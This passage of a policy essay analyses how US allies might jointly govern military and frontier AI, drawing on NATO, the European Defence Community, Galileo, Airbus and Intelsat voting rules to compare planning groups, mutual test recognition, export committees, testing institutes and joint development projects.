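Maven can already do part of the third step. If a country marks an image "not for targeting", NATO staff can attach that instruction to the file so the image does not appear when officers are choosing targets. The project's head of AI, quoted in SIGNAL Media, argues that this is safer than relying on people to remember the restriction. It could also spare commanders from having to keep track of every caveat.

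Agreeing on general rules in advance is the best answer to the problem of speed, and I think it gives allies more influence than a hurried consultation would. Each ally can veto a rule while there is time to argue about it, and keeps control of its own forces afterwards. As in the Nuclear Planning Group, allies would decide policy together, and national authorities would make the final decision to use a weapon.

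But agreed rules cannot cover every situation. The allies might approve attacks on military vehicles and then find the enemy moving troops in ambulances. They would also need to decide what happens if they disagree about changing a rule during the operation. If the old rule stays in force until everyone agrees, a government that regrets a permissive rule cannot tighten it for the others, though it can add its own caveat.

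Software updates create another difficulty. Suppose the allies test a model that wrongly identifies one civilian lorry in every thousand as a military vehicle, and agree to use it on that basis. A new version might work better in deserts but make three times as many mistakes in snow. The written rule would be the same, but the risk would differ from the one the allies had accepted. They would need to require new tests before an updated version could propose targets, and to let members keep using the old one until those tests were done.

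These rules would also cover only operations the allies ran together. The American strikes on Iran were not a NATO operation, so even a strict NATO rule on AI targeting would not have governed them.

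## Whether allies can agree with one another

Allies that act without the United States have to agree on who pays, who votes and where to put what they build. Six West European governments tried to do this for their armies in the early 1950s.

### The European Defence Community

After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Western Europe. France had been under German occupation six years earlier and did not want a German army. In October 1950 its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army in which Germans would serve without having a national army of their own. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create this European Defence Community on 27 May 1952.

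The treaty went much further than NATO. The members planned forty divisions of about 13,000 men, all in the same uniform. Each division would have come from a single country, but the army corps above them would have combined divisions from several. A nine-member Commissariat would have managed the forces and a common budget, and companies would have needed its permission to make or trade in weapons. Members could have kept separate forces only for certain purposes, such as defending overseas territories, so France would have kept some and West Germany none. A council of ministers would have settled some matters by majority vote, but would have had to agree unanimously on the size of the budget.

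West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty. The French National Assembly defeated it on 30 August 1954 by voting 319 to 264 to end debate without a vote on the treaty itself. Communists objected that the army would be directed against the Soviet Union, and Gaullists that France would lose its own army. The Socialists and Radicals were split. Many deputies feared any German rearmament, and because Britain would not join, France would have had no partner strong enough to balance Germany. The Soviet threat also seemed smaller after Stalin's death and the Korean armistice in 1953.

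The governments agreed on a replacement within two months. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 with a national army and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent. It also promised not to withdraw them if most of its West European treaty partners objected, except in an overseas emergency. This gave France a vote on withdrawing British troops, but France also got the German army that Pleven had tried to avoid.

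NATO made the European army easier to reject, because France could refuse it and still have American protection. Allies considering a joint AI project could likewise refuse it and rely on their separate ties to Washington. A testing body would threaten national sovereignty much less than a common army did, but governments would also have less reason to make sacrifices for it.

### Why small allies contribute too little

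The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained another obstacle in their 1966 article "An Economic Theory of Alliances". If NATO deters a Soviet attack, it protects Luxembourg whether or not Luxembourg pays, and protecting Luxembourg doesn't reduce the protection Norway gets. Each government compares the cost of extra spending with the benefit to its own country and ignores the benefit to the others, so the allies together spend too little.

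The largest ally has the most to protect, so it spends the most on defence. Smaller allies then add little, because much of the defence they want already exists. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. But for shared airfields and pipelines, where members had negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay, they found that members with smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income.

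Later economists found that the link between a country's size and its military spending weakened from the late 1960s. One explanation is that a country's armed forces also do things that benefit only that country, such as guarding its coast, so it has a reason to pay for them itself.

A group without the United States may have no member large enough to pay most of the costs, so five states of equal size could all want the same testing body and still fail to build it.

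### Paying for a shared testing body

Suppose the body costs 300 and its warnings about dangerous models are worth 80 to each of the five states, whether or not that state pays. The total benefit is 400, so the body is worth building, but a state that built it alone would lose 220.

| States that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each state outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 60 | 20 | None outside |
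| Four | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Three | 100 | −20, so they cancel it | 0 |

If all five states pay, each gains 20. Any one of them could gain 80 instead by leaving, because the other four would still gain 5 each and have reason to continue. If a second state left, the remaining three would each have to pay 100 for something worth 80, so the project would fail and no state would gain anything. Each state therefore wants to be the only one that leaves.

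A promise to pay does not solve this if a government can break it without penalty. Suppose instead that the agreement takes effect only when all five states have signed, and each must then pay its 60 in advance with no refund. A state that refused to sign would get nothing, while signing would bring it a gain of 20. Leaving later would save it no money. The agreement must require all five signatures, because if four were enough, each state would again hope that the other four would sign without it.

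If every state must sign, each has a veto it can use to bargain. For example, one state could refuse to pay more than 20. The other four might agree, since each would pay 70 and still gain 10. If several states tried this at once, the talks could fail.

A binding commitment also protects the group from outside offers. If only four states are paying and each is free to leave, Washington could end the project by offering one of them a benefit worth slightly more than 5. This is one reason Leicht wanted contributions to his proposed frontier project to be non-refundable.

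The group could also refuse to share the body's findings with states that did not pay. It would be hard to keep withholding the most important findings, because testers who learned that a model could help someone spread a dangerous virus would want neighbouring countries to know. Computing time is much easier to reserve for those who pay. Free riding should therefore be a greater problem for shared testing than for shared computing centres, where governments have more reason to argue about location and jobs.

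### Money for Europe's computing centres

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are large computing centres where companies and researchers could train models. According to Brookings, the EU aimed for €20 billion for them in February 2025, but the tender it opened in July 2026 offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half from the EU and half from national governments. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips would still be American.

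About €4 billion of the planned €10 billion is available or pledged, and the rest is still uncertain. Eighteen of the 27 member governments have pledged a total of about €3 billion and the other nine nothing, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, a Romanian account of a Politico report. Only €1 billion of the EU's own €5 billion is available now, and the rest depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

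The nine governments that pledged nothing may not be free riding. The Dutch government said in March that its budget had no room for the necessary commitments, and that it did not want to book a large amount of computing power in advance. It may doubt that the centres are worth the money. Some potential bidders have doubts too. Fakti.bg reports that the rules require an equal split of capacity between training models and running them, while industry experts put training at only about 30 per cent of demand. The Commission has moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December and then to 4 February 2027, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*.

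The funding rules discourage free riding by requiring any government that wants a centre to commit to buying computing power from its own national project, with a commitment that at least matches the EU's contribution. But they also give each government a reason to support a centre at home, even if another country has cheaper electricity. France, Denmark, Poland and the Czech Republic have each promised €100 million towards one of the smaller centres. The EU plans at most seven centres, so most of the 18 paying governments will not get one unless they share. Brookings finds that member states are also competing over whose companies should lead and who will get the jobs.

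Even if the governments agreed on locations, any one of them could still block the money. All 27 must approve the EU's seven-year budget, and every member state must also ratify changes to the EU's sources of revenue. One national parliament could therefore stop a new EU tax meant to pay for AI, much as the French Assembly stopped the European army. The EU must also start repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028, which will put pressure on the same budget.

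Governments could use public procurement, as Brookings proposes, instead of creating a new EU fund. They could also start with a smaller group. After talks with France in September, the Government of the Netherlands (2026) called cooperation "among willing countries" essential. A small group avoids the vetoes of reluctant governments but lacks their money. In the hypothetical example, three willing states could not afford the testing body.

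### Who belongs to the group and what it may decide

European governments also disagree about how far to include countries outside the EU. In September 2026, twelve members, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, opposed France's attempt to restrict outsiders' role in future EU defence programmes, according to Euractiv's *Douze pays s’opposent à la volonté française d’une préférence européenne*. The next month, Germany and at least three other governments held up a summit statement that would have offered Canada "associate membership" of the EU, according to Daily Sabah's *EU divided over proposed associate membership for Canada*. These positions suggest that Germany would accept Canada in a particular AI project more readily than in a new political institution.

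Allies that agree on who should belong may still disagree about how much to share. Japan's position is that states may supervise AI models differently. This is compatible with joint tests but would be hard to reconcile with a binding vote on whether a model may be released. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) sets out a common position on reducing dependence on foreign technology, but it leaves defence and national security entirely to individual EU members, so military AI would need a separate agreement.

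### France's opposition to Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain arrangement, forced EU members to decide how closely to work with Washington. France described it as an attempt to colonise Europe and thought it contradicted the EU's plan to depend less on foreign technology, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. France denied that it alone had delayed the EU's decision to join.

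Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed the Pax Silica declaration on their own. The European Commission argued that the EU should join as a bloc, and it signed for the EU on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). France's position was weak because keeping the EU out would not have kept Sweden or Greece out. Other members could also argue that Europe would have more influence over the rules from inside.

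Allies were divided again before the San Francisco meeting in November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU governments worried about vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and the effect on their freedom to regulate. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* reports that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed the declaration at the meeting, but the European Commission did not.

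The declaration is not binding, so those four allies gave up little by signing. But they are among the countries the EU would most need in a middle-power group, and they signed rather than hold out to help the EU get clearer definitions.

### Airbus and Galileo

European governments have overcome similar disagreements before, for example in building aircraft. In 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to develop an airliner, the A300, because none of their companies could compete alone with American manufacturers. The British government withdrew in 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell. France and West Germany continued, and the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings.

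The A300 entered service in 1974, but Airbus went more than a year without a new order. Britain returned as a partner in 1979, after the others had taken much of the early risk. Airbus began delivering more airliners than Boeing in 2003, more than thirty years after the project began. Dividing the work between countries still caused trouble. The A380 was about two years late, partly because French and German engineers used incompatible versions of their design software, so the wiring did not fit.

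Brookings argues that Airbus succeeded partly because one organisation was responsible for delivering aircraft and had its own finances and firm orders. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing initiative that produced standards and pilot projects but no competitor to the large American providers. Gaia-X had little capital, and nobody was responsible for a finished product.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is closer to AI in its purpose. European governments wanted an alternative to GPS, which the US military controls. They approved it in March 2002 and planned to have it working in 2008. Private companies were supposed to pay much of the cost, but they could not agree on how to divide the work and the risk, so the EU took over the funding in 2007. Spain also held out for a control centre of its own. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, eight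 years late. By 2020 it had cost about €10 billion, roughly three times the early estimates, although that total includes some running costs.

An increase of that size would have ended the hypothetical testing body, which stops being worthwhile if its cost rises by more than a third. Galileo survived because it was funded through the EU budget, so no member could withhold its share when costs rose. Funding a project this way could also keep governments paying for one they should cancel.

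After Brexit, the EU excluded Britain from sensitive work on Galileo's secure signal, although the British government estimated that Britain had contributed £1.2 billion to the programme. Britain considered building its own satellite navigation system but abandoned the idea in 2020. It would have reason to ask for firmer rights before paying for a European AI project.

EU members have recently agreed to do more joint work in defence. The Council of the EU's *European defence industry* (2026) announced in September that members had chosen the first five "projects of common interest" under a new industrial programme. They can therefore agree on what to build, but have not yet shown they can build it on time.

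The European record provides more support for pooling computing centres and testing staff than for building a joint frontier model of the kind the Oxford blueprint describes. A model released two years late would be far behind its competitors, but a computing centre may still be useful after the same delay.

### Whether American pressure unites allies or divides them

American pressure has often failed to sway Europeans. The United States supported the European Defence Community, and in December 1953 Dulles threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the plan failed. The French Assembly rejected it anyway. In December 2001 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to European defence ministers objecting to Galileo. The EU approved the project three months later, although it agreed in 2004 to change a signal that might have interfered with American military operations.

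The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 brought France and Germany closer together, at least in public. Within days, the two governments called for European AI sovereignty at a technology fair in Paris (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). In November, both supported the Netherlands against the MATCH Act, the American bill on chipmaking equipment.

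Trade pressure had divided the same governments in April. France wanted to add safeguards to the EU's trade deal with the United States, but Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Greece and the Nordic and Baltic members wanted to keep it as agreed, according to To Vima's summary of a Politico report. The European Parliament's proposals included suspending the deal if Washington threatened European territory, as Trump had done over Greenland, and ending it in March 2028 unless the EU renewed it. Spain supported only the end date. The governments could begin talks with the Parliament despite their disagreement because they did not need unanimity and France did not have enough votes to block the majority's position.

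These cases suggest that American pressure unites allies when it harms all of them and none can easily avoid it alone. The June suspension was pressure of this kind, as were the American sanctions on European pipeline suppliers in 1982. Allies are more likely to divide when each can protect itself by making a deal. Germany, for example, had reason to keep a trade agreement that limited tariffs on its exporters, even if France disliked the terms. American export rules also let allies protect themselves individually, by exempting countries that adopt matching controls.

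Allies can also issue joint statements after an American restriction more easily than they can fund joint projects. EU governments had to declare their gigafactory contributions by the end of July, about six weeks after the suspension, and nine still offered nothing. Six weeks is a short time to change a national budget, so the negotiations over the EU's 2028–2034 budget will be a better test. Governments will have had time to decide how much they are willing to pay to depend less on American AI.

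## Institutions the allies could build and how each would decide

Allies have found it easier to agree on a danger than on who should pay or who should vote. A body that makes only one kind of decision gives them less to disagree about. It can also work at the speed that kind of decision requires, since a chip licence can wait for weeks but a decision on a dangerous model may be needed within days, before the model is released.

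The table sets out one plausible version of each of five designs. None of them exists for AI yet.

| Design | Members | Decision rule | Information shared | Speed | Enforcement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning group | Treaty allies | Consensus on policy, national decisions on use | Military plans, warnings of restrictions | Months for policy, days for a warning | None | Stop attending |
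| Mutual recognition of tests | States with competent testers | Each state decides | Test reports and methods | Days after a report arrives | Members stop accepting a poor tester's reports | Short notice, with past reports still valid |
| Export committee | Chip-producing states | Unanimity | Licence applications, intelligence on buyers | Weeks | National customs officers and courts | Easy in law, but may cost access to parts |
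| Testing institute | States that fund it | Director decides, governments can overrule | Unreleased models, dangerous findings | Days | National law, where it exists | Loss of access to later findings |
| Development project | States that contribute | Weighted votes | Model weights, training methods | Days for managers, months for budgets | Suspension from shared computers | No refund |

### A planning group that consults

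Allies could set up a planning group like NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where ministers agree on policy but national authorities decide whether to use a weapon. It would be suited to setting general rules for military AI, such as which tests a targeting system must pass. The United States would have to be a member, because allies would join mainly to influence what it does.

The likely failure is that Washington would tell the group about a decision after making it. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 took effect immediately, so a group that met twice a year would have learned of them from the news.

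It would help if members promised 72 hours' notice before restricting a model that allied hospitals or armed forces use, except in an emergency. Washington could still impose the restriction, but a hospital would have three days to switch to a weaker model. A government that wants to act quickly can usually claim an emergency, so the group should also require a written explanation within a week whenever a member uses the exception.

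### Mutual recognition of test results

Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another country's test report as if its own staff had written it, then decides for itself what to do. Chemical regulators have worked in roughly this way since 1981, when OECD governments agreed to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed common guidelines. For AI, this would suit questions with well-established tests, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Korean, but not tests that rely on classified knowledge.

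If every member accepts the results of any member's institute, developers may take their models to the most lenient one. Suppose one institute finds serious weaknesses in one model out of ten, and a stricter one finds them in four out of ten. A developer that can choose will go to the first. The members could prevent this by assigning testers at random and repeating a few tests at another institute.

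Allies could set up joint testing without the United States, but they would still need developers to give them access to unreleased models. The US government can discourage developers from doing so, as it reportedly did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from AISI.

### An export committee with a veto

An export committee could work like CoCom, where any member could block another's sale of a listed product. It would suit a short list of chips and chipmaking machines. The most useful members would be the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan.

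Taiwan is a difficult case because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest a way round this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts international inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could commit Taiwan to the committee's list, but it would not give Taiwan a veto, despite Taiwan's importance to chipmaking.

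The committee would probably fail if Washington kept its own sales outside the veto, because allied companies would lose business that American companies could keep. No ally could veto the Trump administration's decision to allow Nvidia's H200 sales to China. With a veto, the Dutch government could have blocked those sales, perhaps until ASML got similar treatment.

A committee on AI chips needs the United States because American companies design most of these chips. The Netherlands and Japan could start a smaller committee on lithography machines, which no American company makes, but the United States would keep some control because the machines contain American parts.

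### A testing institute with delegated powers

Governments could also hire a director and staff, and let them choose tests and report findings without each government's approval. This arrangement suits factual questions that need quick answers, such as whether a new model can break into a hospital network. Governments would still decide how much risk to accept.

The allies might let an institution's director act in an emergency before their governments vote. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of a technical body can change some limits on AI development immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. An allied director could similarly order a hold on a model in the member countries, which would end after 14 days unless their governments voted to extend it.

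Most allies would need new laws before such a hold could bind a developer. The EU already has the power to restrict a model, but in Canada or Australia the director could only request a hold.

The institute could exist without the United States, but it might then have no unreleased American models to test. It could also lose its independence if a government that disliked a finding threatened its budget. Funding fixed for several years would help, as would a rule that no single government could dismiss the director.

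### A jointly owned development project

A joint project to build AI models would have to decide where to put computers, who may use them and who gets the finished model. These decisions suit weighted votes, because members that pay more will want more control. Belfield's allied public-private partnership would include the United States. The project proposed by Abecassis and colleagues would exclude it but still depend on chips sold by American companies.

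Their blueprint suggests that members contribute in proportion to their means, as CERN's members do. A country could give money, computing power, data or staff, and its access to the results would depend on how much it gave. If votes also depended on contributions, the members would have to agree on what a hospital dataset or a team of fifty engineers was worth. Members would also have to accept that some would host no major site, because the blueprint calls for fewer core facilities than members.

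The blueprint argues that a model with several owners would be harder to withhold from other countries, because the owners' interests differ. That depends on the voting rule. If every owner must consent before an outsider gets access, any one owner can block it.

Such a project would most likely fail by moving too slowly to keep up with private developers. Members might also insist on a share of the work for their own companies, as governments did with Airbus and Galileo.

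### How Intelsat shared votes under a dominant member

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system, is the best precedent for weighted voting with one dominant member. Its founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), listed 19 prospective members. Each would pay a percentage of an estimated $200 million and have one vote per percentage point. The United States had 61 votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. A member needed 1.5 votes for its own seat on the governing committee, so the Netherlands, with 1.0, had to share a seat.

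The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. But 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, budgets and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. With the opening shares, that meant 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 in total, so they could pass nothing without the United States, but it also needed partners with at least 12.5 votes. Britain and France together had enough, while France and West Germany fell just short with 12.2.

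The treaty also lowered the extra votes needed from 12.5 to 8.5 if the committee was deadlocked on certain decisions about the first satellites for 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so with their support the United States could have overruled all of Western Europe. Britain had 8.4, so its support alone would not have been enough.

New members reduced existing members' shares, but the treaty limited newcomers to a combined 17 per cent. Admitting them could not by itself have taken the American share below about 50.6 per cent, which was still a majority.

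Comsat, an American company, both cast the United States' votes and managed the system. It recommended which satellites to build and chose most contractors, though the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. An AI project would have a similar conflict of interest if an American developer both ran it and voted for the United States.

The 1964 treaty committed its members to negotiate a permanent arrangement, which they aimed to have in force by January 1970. In 1971 they signed the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), which took effect in February 1973. Votes now depended on how much each member used the satellites for certain services. No representative on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the total, and the board divided any excess equally among the others.

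A major decision could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four representatives supported it and together held two-thirds of the votes.
- All but three of the representatives supported it, however many votes they had.

The second route ended the American veto. On a board of twenty, seventeen members could overrule the United States, so it needed three others on its side to block a decision.

Intelsat's members also changed how they awarded contracts. Under the 1964 treaty, the committee was to spread work among members in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. The 1971 treaty dropped that rule and required Intelsat to choose the best bid. An AI project that chose the best bid from the start might avoid some of Galileo's delays.

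The treaties do not state why the United States accepted less control. One likely reason is that an international call needs equipment at both ends, so American satellites were of little use unless foreign telephone services connected to them. The United States needs partners less in AI, because an American model works without allied help. Allies could still copy the promise to renegotiate. They might accept a weak vote at first if the treaty set a date for reviewing it, although Intelsat's members missed their own date by three years.

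### Voting on whether to delay a model's release

Suppose the United States and five allies create a body to vote on frontier model releases, with 60 votes for the United States and 8 for each ally. Suppose also that American law makes the result binding, which it does not now.

With 60 votes, the United States would win every decision made by simple majority, however the allies voted. If decisions instead required 72.5 votes, which is Intelsat's margin of 12.5 added to the largest member's 60, the United States would need two allies, because with one it would have only 68.

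The five allies can divide into supporters and opponents in 32 ways. Washington needs at least two supporters, so it loses in the one case where no ally supports it and the five where only one does. It wins in the other 26. An ally is decisive if Washington would win with its support and lose without it, which happens only when exactly one other ally supports Washington. The other four allies can divide in 16 ways, and in 4 of these exactly one supports Washington. Each ally is therefore decisive in a quarter of the possible cases.

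These counts treat every grouping of allies as equally likely, but in real alliances some groupings are more likely than others. If Britain and Australia always voted with Washington, the other three allies' votes would never affect the outcome. Washington could also make private offers to whichever two allies asked for the least. Raising the threshold to 80 would force it to win over a third ally.

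The body could instead copy Intelsat's later cap on votes. The United States would have 40 votes, and the 20 it lost would be split equally among the five allies, giving each of them 12. Under a two-thirds rule, Washington would need the support of three allies, and 16 of the 32 possible groupings of allies would give it enough votes. If decisions had to be unanimous, it would need all five.

What these rules mean for a release depends on whether the body votes to delay a model or to allow it.

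| Rule | Allies Washington needs to pass a motion | If the model goes out unless members vote to delay it | If the model stays back unless members vote to allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | Washington alone decides | Washington alone decides |
| 72.5 votes | Two | Four allies can stop a delay | Four allies can prevent release |
| Cap of 40 and two-thirds of votes | Three | Three allies can stop a delay | Three allies can prevent release |
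| Unanimity | All five | Any ally can stop a delay | Any ally can prevent release |

Washington can block a motion under every rule in the table. If models are released unless the body votes to delay them, the five allies therefore cannot delay an American model without Washington's consent, even if they all agree. They could if the body also adopted a version of Intelsat's second route, which let nearly all the members decide regardless of their voting weight. With six members, a rule of "all but one" would let the five allies overrule Washington.

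Washington would be very unlikely to accept that rule, or one that withheld models by default. It might let the testing institute's director impose a short hold. If the director could delay a release for 14 days and an extension needed 72.5 votes, the allies could not hold the model indefinitely without Washington's support. But they would have two weeks to repair their own systems and argue for a longer delay.

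Intelsat's 60-day limit would be too long here, because the US government's own examination of a model lasts up to 30 days. Allies would probably have to test at the same time as American officials and vote within days of the results.

A body without the United States could delay a model only in its members' own markets, and only if their laws allowed it. Their hospitals would not use the model during the delay, but criminals could still use it from elsewhere to attack those hospitals.

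### A council of the United States and China

Unlike these allied designs, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to halt work towards superintelligence worldwide until it is safe to continue. The institute, an American organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods.

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. Other countries could join the council's discussions only by invitation and could not vote. The council could admit more members later, and the authors expect that countries with leverage over AI development might get seats. The Netherlands and Japan would have a strong claim because of their chipmaking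 equipment.

Until then, American allies would be on the first two steps of the ladder, although the rules would affect them greatly. The treaty would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². If a French company wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the training in writing. France would have no formal say. It would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility.

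The authors defend the small council as quicker and more flexible, and argue that no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers. They concede that neither power is currently willing to sign one.

The treaty would restrain the United States more than any of the five allied designs, because Washington could not relax a limit without Beijing's consent. An ally might therefore prefer the treaty to a weak vote in an allied body if it mainly feared an uncontrolled American AI race. It would have less reason to if its main fear was losing access to American AI, since it would then depend on decisions in both Washington and Beijing.

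### How a member could leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines NATO's members and China signing an agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI. He recommends that the agreement last five years, while a new organisation works out what would make it safe to relax the limit. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

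An extension would need agreement, so one reluctant government could apparently end the limits by refusing. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead let a chosen group of members decide. But if that group were the United States and China, the other allies would again have no vote.

He would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. His main concern is that a country outside the agreement might build enough computing power to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond.

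The notice period gives less protection against a member that already has the computers, because it could prepare its data and software during that time and start training on the day it left. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Finke reviewed eight treaty regimes on arms and the environment, and none specified an achievement that would end it. They mostly set rules for members that want to leave early. The United States used such rules to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and later to give notice twice under the Paris climate agreement. Allies should therefore plan for the strongest member to leave, as well as for a small one to break the rules.

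Intelsat's members could leave with three months' notice, but they had to pay what they owed and contribute to the cost of existing contracts. Under the 1971 treaty, a member also lost its vote as soon as its notice arrived, so it could not obstruct the others while it was leaving. An AI project could adopt both rules.

These rules would not be enough if the departing member supplied the models. The allies might ask the United States to promise another year of access after it left, but a government willing to leave might break that promise too. A copy of the model on allied computers would be more reliable, though it would become outdated. Washington would have to hand over the copy at the start, when its fear of leaks would make it most reluctant.

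A testing institute would have the opposite problem, because a departing member would take secrets with it. That member's staff would remember how to get round a model's safeguards, and no refund or penalty could change that. The institute could limit the damage by giving each national team only the findings it needed, but each member would then know less about the model they had tested together.
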